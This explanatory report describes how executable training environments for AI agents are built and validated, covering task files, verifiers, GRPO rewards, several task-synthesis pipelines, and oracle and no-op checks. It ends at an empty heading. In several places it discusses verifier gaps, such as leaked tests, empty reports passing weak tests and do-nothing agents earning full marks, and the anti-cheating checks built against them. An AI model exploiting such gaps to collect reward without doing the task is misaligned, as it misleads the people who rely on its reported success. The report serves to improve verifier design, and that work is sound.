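# Executable, verifiable environments for training AI agents: reference solutions and test verifiers

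## What a training environment contains and how it produces a reward

Here, an AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command and reading the output before issuing the next, until it stops or runs out of time. Developers train agents on executable tasks, each packaged as a training environment with four parts. The *instruction* states the task in plain language. The *workspace* is the machine where the agent works, usually a container (an isolated, disposable Linux system) holding files, programs and sometimes running services. The *reference solution* is a stored script meant to complete the task. The *verifier* is a program, usually a set of tests, that inspects the workspace after the agent finishes and returns a number, the reward.

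Many papers call the workspace alone "the environment". *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment more formally as a partially observable Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the agent observes, and a reward function. For a terminal task, the state is everything on the machine, an action is a command, and an observation is the text the command prints. The state is only partially observable because that text doesn't show all of it. For example, a command can change a service's configuration and print nothing, so the agent may not notice what it has done.

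Environments are useful for training because they return the consequences of any path the agent takes, whereas a recorded demonstration shows only one path through a task. However, *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* estimates that benchmarks built for evaluation contain only a few dozen to a few hundred handwritten tasks, far too few for reinforcement learning. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi et al., 2026) reports that human-written tasks and successful demonstrations cost hundreds to thousands of dollars per task. Its own pipeline, which uses a language model to write tasks, produced 37,484 of them at roughly five cents each.

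### The files of a task

Much of the recent work on terminal tasks uses one file format, Harbor. Harbor is a framework for running agents in containers, made by the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A Harbor task is a directory:

| File or folder | Role | Can the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| `instruction.md` | instruction | yes |
| `environment/Dockerfile` | recipe for the workspace | only the container built from it |
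| `solution/solve.sh` | reference solution | no |
| `tests/` (with `test.sh`) | verifier | no |
| `task.toml` | settings | no |

The settings file specifies time limits for the agent and the verifier, the container's processors and memory, and whether the container is allowed internet access. According to Harbor's *Task Structure*, the solution folder is optional, but without it there is no stored solution to run as a check on the task.

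Harbor hides the tests and the solution from the agent mostly by controlling when they enter the container. It copies the tests in at run time, and it adds the solution folder only when a real agent is replaced by the "Oracle agent", which simply executes the stored script. Harbor also keeps the build files in a separate `environment/` folder. In the older Terminal-Bench format, they were stored alongside everything else, and Harbor's developers report that task authors sometimes accidentally copied the tests into the container image, where an agent could have read them.

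The agent works from the instruction and whatever it can discover in the workspace. To accept a task, Li, Shi and colleagues require what they call contract validity, which means that the verifier checks only requirements that the instruction states or that the agent can infer from the workspace.

### A constructed example

The following task is invented for this report, and later sections reuse it. The workspace contains a log file, `/home/user/app.log`, with 200 lines, of which 17 contain the word ERROR. The instruction reads:

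> Count the lines in `/home/user/app.log` that contain the word ERROR. Write the number to `/home/user/report.json` as a JSON object with the single key `error_count`.

The reference solution, `solution/solve.sh`, has five lines:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
log=/home/user/app.log
out=/home/user/report.json
count=$(grep -c ERROR "$log")
echo "{\"error_count\": $count}" > "$out"
```

The test file makes two assertions, one about the file and one about the number in it:

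```python
import json, os

REPORT = "/home/user/report.json"

def test_report_exists():
    assert os.path.exists(REPORT)

def test_error_count():
    assert json.load(open(REPORT))["error_count"] == 17
```

The script `tests/test.sh` runs this file with pytest, the usual Python test runner, and writes 1 to a reward file if both tests pass and 0 otherwise.

### One rollout, from container start to reward

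A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. It begins when Harbor builds the container image from the Dockerfile, or fetches a prebuilt one, and starts a fresh container. Harbor then passes the instruction to the agent. Harbor's reference agent, Terminus-2, runs in a separate process outside the container and gives the model one tool, a terminal session to which the model sends keystrokes.

On the log task, one model might list the home directory, print a few lines of `app.log` to see their format, run `grep`, write the result to `report.json`, print that file to check it, and stop. Another might write a Python script. A third might read through the log, do the count itself, and enter 17 using a text editor.

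Once the agent stops, Harbor copies the test folder to `/tests` inside the container and runs `test.sh`. The script must write a number to `/logs/verifier/reward.txt`, or several named numbers to `reward.json` in the same folder. Harbor reads the result and saves the logs to the host machine, and the container can then be deleted. Training libraries wrap the same sequence in a few function calls. In Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, a `reset` call starts the container and returns the instruction, the model's tool calls run inside the container, and the verifier runs once at the end.

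The verifier examines the workspace as the agent left it. It does not compare the agent's commands with those in `solve.sh`, so an agent earns 1 whether it used `grep`, wrote a Python script or found the answer by reading. The design deliberately allows this because most tasks have many good solutions, but it also means the verifier has no record of how the 17 got into the file.

The final state that a verifier can check depends on where it runs. In the agent's own container, it can test whether a web server is still answering requests. Since May 2026, Harbor (2026) has also let task authors run the verifier in a second container, partly as a security boundary. That container receives only the files listed in `task.toml`. Running processes are not transferred, so in a task about a web server, evidence that the server works would have to be written to a file first.

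### Two uses of the reward

The simpler way to use the reward is as a filter. A developer runs an agent many times on a pool of tasks, discards the failed rollouts, and trains a model to reproduce the rest token by token. This is called supervised fine-tuning on successful rollouts, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a version in which the model learns from its own filtered outputs. Agent developers often train on a stronger model's rollouts instead.

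In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 491 successful rollouts, sampled from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, from 7.0% to 20.6%. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) used more rollouts and reached 40.2%. Of their 17,906 attempts, 6,457 succeeded. They kept 5,016 of those after capping each task at three rollouts, because repeated teacher solutions to the same task made the student model worse. Only attempts that passed the verifier could enter the training set, which excluded the 11,449 failures.

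Reinforcement learning uses the failures as well. The model being trained produces the rollouts itself, and the training algorithm makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. That requires a standard of comparison. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which originated in *DeepSeekMath*, drops the second network and compares several rollouts of the same task with each other. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the group-relative advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

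$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Hugging Face's example configuration uses groups of eight rollouts. If two of eight rollouts of the log task earn 1 and six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. In general, with rewards of 0 and 1 and a share $p$ of successes, a success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the algorithm reinforces each success more strongly when successes are rarer.

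When the reward arrives only at the end, every token the model generated in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the agent ran a useless command before producing a correct report, the update reinforces that command too. The objective also has one term that caps how far a single step can move the model and another that penalizes drift from a reference copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GRPO with 16 outputs per question and made the method widely known for mathematics and coding problems.

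If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) A task therefore provides no training signal under GRPO unless the current model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails.

One remedy is a finer reward. In *SETA*, a pipeline that generates terminal tasks, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced the all-or-nothing reward with the fraction of tests passed, plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing all of them. On the log task, a report with the wrong number would then earn 0.5 and a correct one 1.2. The change raised the share of their tasks with useful variation in reward from 49% to 86%. It also makes training rely more heavily on each single test, because passing any one of them now earns the agent some reward. Another remedy is to fine-tune the model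 on successful rollouts until it solves at least some tasks, and only then begin reinforcement learning. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* calls this order nearly universal.

Dividing by the standard deviation is open to dispute. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), in reviewing a proposal to drop the division, points out that it magnifies lopsided results because the standard deviation shrinks as a group approaches unanimity. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. A possible argument for keeping the division is that the model should learn from a first success on a hard task. But this argument assumes that the success was real, and the division magnifies a verifier's mistake just as much.

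### Why tasks from scratch are harder to check than tasks from GitHub

The first large sets of executable tasks for software agents used tests that developers had already written as verifiers. On GitHub, the main host of open-source software, users report bugs and request features as *issues*, and contributors answer with *pull requests*, proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review and merge. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and required at least one to go from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

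Such a record provides the four parts almost automatically. The issue serves as the instruction, the code before the fix as the workspace, the merged fix as the reference solution, and the tests as the verifier. The fix and the new tests come from the same pull request, so they are not fully independent. But maintainers had accepted both for reasons unrelated to training a model, and the project's older tests (a median of 51 per task) help catch fixes that break something else. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports that human annotators still had to screen the collection later for vague issues and overly strict tests, which led to SWE-bench Verified.

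The drawback of mining is that history contains only so many suitable pull requests, and old code is hard to install. SWE-Gym, the set from Pan and colleagues, applied the recipe to training tasks. It took about 200 hours of human work to get 2,438 of them running. The projects that followed replaced pieces of the human record with generated ones:

- R2E-Gym, by Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), starts from ordinary commits, which are far more plentiful than issue-linked pull requests. A language model writes the problem statement from the code change and the failing tests, and generates tests where a commit has none. The result is 8,135 tasks.
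- SWE-smith starts from a working project and damages it. A model or a simple program inserts a bug, and the pipeline keeps the bug only if it breaks a test that used to pass. Yang and colleagues made about 50,000 tasks this way from 128 projects, for $1,360.

Researchers have not settled how much is lost when synthetic tasks replace real ones. Jain and colleagues trained one model on 400 rollouts from real issues and another on 400 from their synthetic ones, and the two scored 28.0% and 27.8% on SWE-bench Verified. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) concludes that real data is inherently better, because in a controlled comparison an agent trained on the much larger synthetic set, SWE-smith, was slightly weaker than one trained on the real set, SWE-Gym. The comparison does not justify that conclusion, since the two sets also differ in their projects and in the size and kind of their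 bugs. The two groups in the study by Jain and colleagues have fewer such differences, but both use real code changes, so the result mainly concerns the wording of the task.

Even SWE-smith uses tests written by the project's own developers, and the undamaged code is a solution known to pass them. A terminal task usually has no comparable outside evidence. For example, nobody filed an issue about the ERROR lines in `app.log`, and no maintainer merged a fix. Shen and colleagues name this lack of pull requests and issues as the central obstacle to scaling up terminal tasks, because without them the pipeline has to create the workspace, the instruction and the verification logic together.

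In many pipelines, the same model writes both the reference solution and the tests. Running the solution against the tests is still worthwhile, because it catches scripts that crash and tests that nothing could pass. But a pass is weaker evidence that the tests are correct when the task is written from scratch than when it is mined, because a mined task's solution is a fix that people had already judged to be right. When one model writes both, the solution and the tests can rest on the same assumption, one that the instruction never mentions.

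## How a pipeline writes a task from scratch

A synthesis pipeline is a series of calls to a language model, with ordinary programs between them that build containers, run scripts and throw out failures. Each call reads some of the existing parts of the task and writes a new one. Pipelines differ mainly in which part they write first and how often they run code along the way.

### Starting from the instruction

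The most direct order is to write the request first and then build everything it needs. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this without any repository, forum post or existing task, starting from the name of a domain such as networking or data science. The pipeline gives a chat model a system prompt describing the kind of task wanted, followed only by the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continues by writing what a user might ask. This draft follows a template with a title, a one-sentence objective, a short scenario and a checklist of six to ten steps. Another model call rejects drafts that are vague, that need a GPU or an outside login, or that an agent could not finish in about an hour on one machine.

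Nobody can run such a draft, because it has no files and no exact output. Five further stages turn it into a Harbor task:

| Stage | What it writes | Main constraints in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refinement | `instruction.md` | absolute file paths, exact output formats, no hints about the solution or tests |
| 2. Workspace | Dockerfile and input files | builds on a fixed Ubuntu image, installs no extra packages |
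| 3. Solution | `solve.sh` | meets every requirement in the instruction |
| 4. Verifier | `test.sh` and a pytest file | rejects lazy work, accepts other valid methods |
| 5. Configuration | `task.toml` | time limits, processors, memory and storage that suit the finished task |

For the log task, the draft might be just "How many errors has the application logged?" The refinement stage would add the path of the log, the path of the report and the key `error_count`.

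Every stage also reads a shared directory, `agent_logs/`, which holds a record of the stages before it. Suppose the second stage creates `application.log` although the instruction mentions `app.log`. A solver that reads only the instruction would write a script for a file that doesn't exist, but one that also reads the record can see the real name. The record makes such mistakes less likely. Peng and colleagues say that it prevents errors such as "a verifier evaluating non-existent artifacts", but a stage can read the record and still get a name wrong, and the directory doesn't detect that.

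Because the tests in the fourth stage are written after the solution, they can copy its accidental details and reject other correct work. The prompt therefore asks the model to follow four steps for each assertion: draft the check, imagine a lazy agent that submits an empty file or invented values, imagine an expert who solves the task by another method, and write a final version that rejects the lazy submission and accepts the expert's. In the log task, `test_report_exists` would be ruled out at the second step because an empty file passes it. The prompt calls this process "mental iteration", and the model does not have to run the imagined submissions.

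Each stage ends with a check that its output files exist, and the pipeline retries the stage if any are missing. A `solve.sh` that crashes on its first line passes this check, as does a test file that no solution could satisfy. Peng and colleagues want the solution to show that the task is achievable and to serve as a reference for testing the verifier, but someone has to run it before it can do either.

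Their evidence that the verifiers work is indirect. They sampled two rollouts on each of 602 generated environments, kept the environments where one rollout passed more tests than the other, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to prefer the better one. The model's score rose from 4.78% to 6.10% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and fell from 14.69% to 14.38% on Terminal-Bench 1.0. The gain on 2.0 is smaller than the reported spread of the starting score (±1.83 points), so it is weak evidence about the quality of the tests.

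### Writing down the expected result first

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) also begins with text, but its first model call produces both the request that the agent will read and a privileged section that the agent never sees. The call takes a randomly chosen category, complexity level and scenario, for example log analysis, several steps, and an engineer debugging a server. The privileged section lists exact file contents, paths and expected states. For the log task, it would contain the text of `app.log` and the number 17.

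The second stage writes a container definition and initial-state tests. These tests check that the workspace is ready for the agent, for example that the right files and directories exist or that a certain process is running. The pipeline builds the container and runs the tests inside it. If any fail, the model receives the output and rewrites the container definition. If tests still fail after three rounds of this, the pipeline discards the task. This stage would catch a missing log file only if one of the tests looks for it.

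In the third stage, the model uses the request, the privileged section and the initial-state tests to write the final-state tests, which become the verifier. The pipeline then runs the new tests on the untouched workspace to confirm that they fail. No stage produces a reference solution. Gandhi and colleagues instead keep only tasks that a strong model solves at least once in 16 attempts, which removes about half of the candidates and leaves 3,255.

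This design executes more than LiteCoder's file check does, but its expected values are still only a model's claims. For example, a model might write a 200-line log and state that 17 lines contain ERROR when 18 do. The container can still build and the initial-state tests can pass, but the final tests will require the wrong answer. The filter would probably remove this task, because an agent that counts correctly would fail it every time. The filter would be less reliable if the error affected only an unusual case that some attempts happened to miss.

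### Growing the solution first

In RST (Recursive Synthetic Terminal Tasks), Li and colleagues first lengthen the solution script of a working task, then fit the tests and the instruction to the new script. They use this order because a model asked for a harder instruction can write a longer one that involves the same work. When the script is lengthened first, the added difficulty consists of commands that have to be executed.

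The process begins with 639 tasks from TerminalWorld, a dataset that other researchers built from records of real terminal sessions. RST therefore doesn't start from an empty page, although a model writes everything after that. One rewrite goes as follows:

1. A program scans the seed task for things that could support an extension, such as databases, logs or build scripts. It scores 40 kinds of rewrite, among them converting a file format, repairing a configuration and tracing an error through logs. A model call confirms the best-scoring one or picks an alternative.
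2. The model writes a contract for the new task. The contract lists the behavior to preserve, the new requirement, the files each step should produce, at least four checks, and the shortcuts that the tests must reject. It also separates what the instruction must state from what the agent can discover in the workspace.
3. The model extends `solve.sh`.
4. It writes the tests from the contract, with orders not to copy incidental details of the script.
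5. It writes a short instruction. At this point it sees a filtered list of acceptance conditions and not the full tests, so that it doesn't turn the instruction into a copy of them.
6. If the new script needs another file or dependency, the model changes the workspace.
7. A last call lists every file that the tests require and every file that the script creates, compares the two lists, and repairs what doesn't match.

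On the log task, a rewrite might split the log into several compressed files and add a configuration file that lists which ones belong to the current release. The script would also have to read the configuration and unpack the right files. The tests would check the new total, and the instruction might need only one more sentence.

Before running a candidate task, the pipeline applies two automatic checks. One rejects trivial rewrites (fewer than three files, eight lines of solution or twelve lines of tests changed) and instructions longer than 180 words or 1.6 times the length of the seed's. The other verifies, among other things, that every file the tests require comes from either the script or the workspace. The pipeline then builds a fresh sandbox and performs an oracle run. A failed candidate gets at most two rounds of repair, in which the model reads the logs and may edit the task's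 files but may not weaken the tests. Accepted tasks must also pass a check that their instructions and tests are consistent.

Each round's accepted tasks become the seed pool for the next, with limits on how many descendants one task can have. The first of the fifteen rounds produced 2,820 of the 37,484 tasks. In each round, between 74.5% and 81.5% of candidates passed, with no downward trend.

The tasks grew as intended. From the first round to the fifteenth, the median solution grew from 67 lines to 374 and the median number of commands from 40 to 244, while the median instruction grew only from 85 words to 122. Li and colleagues trace one family of tasks through the rounds. In the seed task, the agent must run a comparison tool on two pairs of JSON files and save the results in three formats, which takes a 10-line script. After one round, the list of comparisons has moved into a configuration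 file, and the script has 66 lines. By the fifth round, the configuration may be invalid, and the agent must diagnose and repair it (219 lines). In the fifteenth, the agent must fix both the configuration and the data, regenerate every report, write reports on the diagnosis and validation, and pass the project's tests (347 lines).

The tasks also became much harder to pass. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given four attempts per task, solved 90% of a sample from the first round and 2.5% of a sample from the last. Li and colleagues infer that the tasks are genuinely more difficult, because the model and its settings stayed the same. That rules out a change in the solver, but broken tasks could also explain some of the failures, since a long script with many tests has more room for a hidden requirement.

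A later audit shows that this is a real possibility. In *T1*, a project from the same group, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 15,000 RST tasks that had already been through executable validation. It accepted 5,902, rated 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847, or 39%. It rejected tasks for hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts in the solution and tests too weak to confirm the goal. Yang and colleagues then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and audited them again. The model's judgments can also be wrong, and its counts cover all fifteen rounds, so they don't establish how much of the fall from 90% to 2.5% comes from defects. In RST's own checks, instructions and tests agreed better in later rounds.

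### What the order of construction changes

Before the full run, Li and colleagues tested the two main design choices in a two-by-two experiment. One choice was whether to write the instruction or the solution first. The other was whether each round should draw on the original seeds or on the tasks accepted in the previous round. The generating model, kinds of rewrite, static checks and repair budget were the same in all four groups. The table gives the share of candidates that passed validation, averaged over three rounds:

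| | Original seeds every round | Seeds from the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction first | 41.8% | 55.0% |
| Solution first | 65.9% | 74.1% |

Writing the solution first adds 24.1 points in the left column and 19.1 in the right. Reusing accepted tasks adds 13.2 points in the upper row and 8.2 in the lower.

Li and colleagues call this a pilot with small and variable numbers of candidates, and they give no error bars, but their first-round results allow a rough estimate of the noise. That round has no earlier tasks to reuse, so both columns use the original seeds and should differ only by chance. They differ by 3.8 points with the instruction first and by 2.1 with the solution first. The effect of order is several times larger than these differences. The effect of reuse is less certain, especially in the lower row.

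A more basic limit is that the experiment measures how often tasks pass validation, which requires a task's stored solution to pass its stored tests. A model that can read the finished script while writing the tests should achieve this more often, including when the script and tests share a mistake. The experiment shows that solution-first construction wastes fewer candidates, which matters for cost. But nobody trained a model on each group's output, so it doesn't show that the surviving tasks teach an agent more.

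One comparison looks at the quality of the surviving tasks. Li and colleagues made tasks in both orders with a single rewrite each, took the 40 best from each set, and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro score them from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as clarity and fairness of the tests. The instruction-first tasks averaged 4.59 and the solution-first tasks 4.63, which is practically no difference. However, scoring only the top 40 would hide any difference among the rest, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also the model that generates RST's tasks.

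*FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on the order of steps. Its pipeline turns published "skills" (written procedures for agents) into terminal tasks. The pipeline builds and repairs the workspace first. The model then writes the instruction and the solution while it can inspect the running container, so it can see a changed filename or port. The pipeline then runs the solution, and the model writes the tests last, when it can see the workspace before and after that run. RST, by contrast, executes its script only once all the parts are written.

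To test this sequence, Shi and colleagues generated tasks from the same 100 scenarios in three ways. All three groups could repair failed tasks, but with different limits:

| Order | Reached validation | Valid at first | Valid after repair | Repair rounds allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, solution, tests | 99 | 46 | 83 | 5 |
| Instruction, tests, solution | 91 | 22 | 63 | 3 |
| All three in one model call | 96 | 36 | 65 | 3 |

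The unequal limits make the numbers after repair hard to compare, but the first-attempt results are easier to compare. Of the 88 scenarios that reached validation in all three groups, 29 gave a valid task only when the solution came before the tests, and 9 only when the tests came first. Chance would rarely produce such a split (p = 0.0017). Writing the solution first also did better than writing everything in one call, 27 scenarios to 18, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Disagreements between the parts made up 56.5% of the failures when the tests came before the solution. They made up only 13.3% with a single call, but many more of those tasks got files, formats or paths in the workspace wrong.

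In both FACET and RST, tests agree with a solution more often if the solution already exists when the tests are written. FACET's result does not otherwise confirm RST's, because the two experiments vary different things. FACET's best order still puts the instruction before the solution, while RST writes the instruction near the end.

*CLI-Universe* (2026) gives up this advantage by having a model write the tests first, from the finished workspace and a plan of the task. A solution agent then receives a hint from the plan and works in that workspace until an attempt succeeds. The tests must fail before the attempt and pass after it. They cannot copy a solution's quirks because no solution exists when the model writes them. FACET's results suggest that more candidates will fail, and neither experiment on order measured whether the surviving candidates have fairer tests.

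### Running existing software to get the answers

In all of these pipelines, a language model decides what the correct result is, either by stating it or by writing the script that produces it. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as RST, takes the result from existing software instead. It starts with a workflow, which is a program, such as a simulator or an analysis tool, that turns a structured input into an output. The pipeline runs the workflow on many inputs and divides the results into two sets. The agent sees the first set as examples and must write a new program that behaves like the workflow, without access to the workflow's code. The verifier runs the agent's program on the inputs from the second set, which are hidden from the agent, and compares its outputs with the workflow's.

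In symbols, if $f$ is the workflow, $g$ the agent's program and $S$ the set of hidden inputs, the score is

$$r = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} J(g(s), f(s)),$$

where $J$ is a comparison that returns a number between 0 and 1. The agent passes only if $r = 1$ and its program also clears some checks against shortcuts. In one case, the workflow draws gears in the design program OpenSCAD. The agent sees a gear with six teeth, and the hidden input asks for eighteen, so a program that always draws the first gear fails.

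The workflow thus serves as the reference solution and also supplies the expected outputs. No model has to count the ERROR lines in its head. The pipeline made six tasks from each of 500 workflows, for a total of 3,000, with an average of 5.2 public and 2.8 hidden inputs per task. It releases a task only if:

- the workflow runs successfully and gives the same output each time for the same input;
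- the output changes measurably with the input;
- the workflow itself passes the verifier;
- three simple cheats fail, each of which submits one of the public outputs in place of a computed answer.

The hard part of this method is designing $J$. Two correct programs can save the same shape with different file contents, or differ in the last decimal place of a result, so a byte-by-byte comparison would reject correct outputs. Someone still has to decide which differences matter in each domain. Li and colleagues used 35,873 constructed cases to set these tolerances. In a later blind review of 200 outputs, the verifier accepted 2 of the 100 that were wrong and rejected 2 of the 100 that were right.

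This method has three limits that no comparison rule can fix. The workflow's output counts as correct even when the workflow has a bug. Tasks average fewer than three hidden inputs, so a program can pass while getting other inputs wrong. Every task also requires reconstructing a program from examples, which excludes work such as repairing a server or cleaning up a repository.

### The same scheme with databases and tools

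The same choice of order applies to pipelines for business software. In these environments the agent has tools such as "list orders" or "book appointment" instead of a terminal, and the workspace is a database that the tools read and change.

In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present Agent World Model, a pipeline that writes tasks before it builds the software for them. A model generates 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop, from the names of 100 popular websites and writes ten tasks for each scenario. The tasks serve as the specification for the software. The model designs a database with the tables that the tasks need and fills it with sample records, so that a task to cancel an order has an order to cancel. It then writes the code, which averages almost 2,000 lines and 35 tools per environment. Models in early trials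 struggled to write that much code directly, so the model first writes a description of the tools and works from that. Finally, it writes code for each task that compares the database before and after the agent's work. A language model reads the results of this comparison and decides the reward.

The pipeline runs each component it generates and returns any error message to the model, up to five times. Wang and colleagues report success rates of 87% to 88% for the database, the sample data and the code, with about 1.1 attempts on average. The whole process cost $57.09 per 100 samples. To save money, they tolerated errors in up to 10% of cases at each stage. The success rates mostly measure whether components run. A cancellation tool that returns "success" but leaves the order open could pass these checks, and the build stages include no reference solution that might expose the error.

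Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) does include one. In its example, a customer wants a Swedish massage at a spa. The stored solution has three tool calls: list the services, list the therapists, and book the appointment. The pipeline replays these calls and requires the verifier to return 0 on the original database and 1 on the changed one. As in RST, the model starts with an easy task and extends it, here through five levels with more records, tools and conditions. A level enters the collection only if a separate model solves it at roughly the intended rate. The pipeline produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains. The average stored solution grew from 2.5 calls at the lowest level to 20.5 at the highest.

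*ToolSpace* (2026) applies solution-first construction to tool use, starting with an executable chain of tool calls. A model examines the chain and the changes it made, then writes a request that could have led to them. The request leaves out the tool names and the order of the calls. The verifier checks the final state, certain fields in the returned results, and some intermediate states. Checking intermediate states ties the verifier more closely to the original solution, because an agent could reach the same final state without passing through them.

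## What the reference solution proves, and what can replace it

When a task comes with a reference solution, a pipeline can check the finished task with two short runs, and neither needs a language model. In the oracle run, the pipeline starts a fresh workspace, executes the reference solution and then runs the verifier, which should pass. In the no-op run, it runs the verifier on an untouched workspace, and the verifier should fail. For their FACET pipeline, Shi and colleagues write both runs as one condition for accepting a task:

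$$\text{accept} = B \wedge \neg V(e_0) \wedge (e_T \neq \bot) \wedge V(e_T)$$

Here $B$ means that the container builds, $e_0$ is the workspace at the start, and $e_T$ is the workspace after the solution runs. The symbol $\bot$ stands for a solution that crashes, and $V(e)$ is true if state $e$ passes the verifier.

### Why one run is not enough

A single test can behave in four ways across the two runs:

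| Behavior of the test | No-op run (should fail) | Oracle run (should pass) | Exposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | fails | **passes never** | oracle run |
| Always passes | **passes** | passes | no-op run |
| Passes only before the work | **passes** | **fails** | both |
| Passes only after the work | fails | passes | neither |

Both runs are needed to rule out broken tests, because a test that always fails gives the expected result in the no-op run, and one that always passes does so in the oracle run.

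The log-counting task shows how easily the first kind gets through. Suppose the model that writes the tests gets the path of the report wrong:

```python
REPORT = "/home/user/app.log/report.json"
```

Since `app.log` is a file, not a folder, nothing can exist at that path. Both tests fail on the untouched workspace, as the no-op run requires, but they also fail after an agent has counted the lines and written the report correctly. A pipeline that checks only that the tests fail before the work will accept this task, though a single oracle run would be enough to reject it.

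Some pipelines make only the first demand. *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2026) turns published skills into 5,723 terminal tasks. It checks that each task's tests run without syntax or import errors and that all of them fail on the initial workspace. The tests for the impossible report would meet both conditions. The pipeline writes a step-by-step guideline instead of a solution script, so it has nothing to execute that could expose the mistake. A teacher model then attempts each task, and its rollouts stay in the dataset whether or not they pass. An impossible test does little direct harm there, but if the task were reused for reinforcement learning, no rollout could earn the full reward.

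A pipeline can apply the no-op rule to each test or only to the overall verdict. Suppose the log task gains a third test, which confirms that the agent left `app.log` unchanged. This test passes on an untouched workspace. FACET would still accept the task, because the verifier as a whole fails. SETA would reject it, because it requires every test to fail in the no-op run. The stricter rule suits SETA's per-test reward, since an agent that did nothing would otherwise receive a third of the basic amount. But under this rule, a test for collateral damage has to check the finished work as well, or it can't be in the verifier. The oracle run doesn't require a choice between the two rules, because one impossible test is enough to make the overall verdict fail.

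In some tasks, the correct final state is the same as the initial one, for example when an agent should refuse a request. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined 146 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests by reading and changing a database. In 24 of them, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so the oracle run and the no-op run end with identical data and comparing databases cannot distinguish them. In 23 of the 24, no other check affects the score, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The verifier for such a task needs to check something else, such as what the agent told the customer.

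Verdicts can also vary between runs, for instance when a test queries a service that is still starting up. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of an open-weight model, therefore requires a reward of 1 in all five oracle runs and a reward of 0 in all five no-op runs. If a test passes correct work 90% of the time, the task has a 90% chance of passing one oracle run but only a 59% chance of passing all five.

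Even so, the two runs test the verifier on only two final states. In the log task, a verifier containing only `test_report_exists` would give the right result on both runs, but it would also pass an empty report. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a paper on training computer-use agents, therefore also requires the verifier to withhold full marks from a set of near-misses.

### What the solution contributes

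The reference solution first proves that the task is solvable, in a narrow sense. At least one series of commands leads from the starting workspace to a state that the tests accept. This proof says nothing about whether an agent could find those commands. A script for the log task could consist of one line:

```bash
echo '{"error_count": 17}' > /home/user/report.json
```

A reference solution that just writes 17 would pass the oracle run even if the log contained 18 ERROR lines and the tests wrongly required 17. A script that counts those lines with `grep` would write 18 and fail, which would reveal the mistake. Passing the oracle run is therefore evidence that the tests require the right number only if the solution computes that number.

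*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guideline for people who write tasks by hand, treats this kind of script as a warning sign. The solution should run commands that reveal the problem before it applies a fix, as an agent would have to. If it goes straight to the fix, the task's author may have relied on knowledge that the instruction doesn't give. The guideline's example is a script that cleans up misspelled invoice data by comparing strings with Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits that separate two strings. Although the script looks fair, its author also chose the misspellings, and the method might have failed on others that were equally plausible.

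*Good Benchmarks* (2026) gives the same advice and adds a stricter test, that the task's author should be able to explain every step from the instruction to the accepted answer. It says many tasks are underspecified because their authors built them with an AI and then removed parts of the solution, without evidence that anyone could work out the missing parts from what remained.

The solution's second use is as a positive control for the verifier. In a laboratory, a positive control is a sample known to contain the substance a test should detect, so a negative result means the test is faulty. The oracle run works the same way, but only if there is independent reason to believe the solution is right. There is such a reason for a fix merged on GitHub, but usually not for a script that a model wrote from scratch for a task.

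Third, the solution often supplies the values that the tests expect, as in FACET, where the model can read them from the finished workspace. This saves the model from working them out, but it weakens the positive control. Suppose `solve.sh` used `grep -ci`, which ignores case, and three further lines of the log contained "error" in lower case. The script would report 20, tests based on its output would require 20, and the oracle run would pass. An agent that followed the instruction and counted 17 would fail. The oracle run would not reveal the conflict, though the model that writes the tests might detect it because it also has the instruction.

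### Assumptions shared by the solution and the tests

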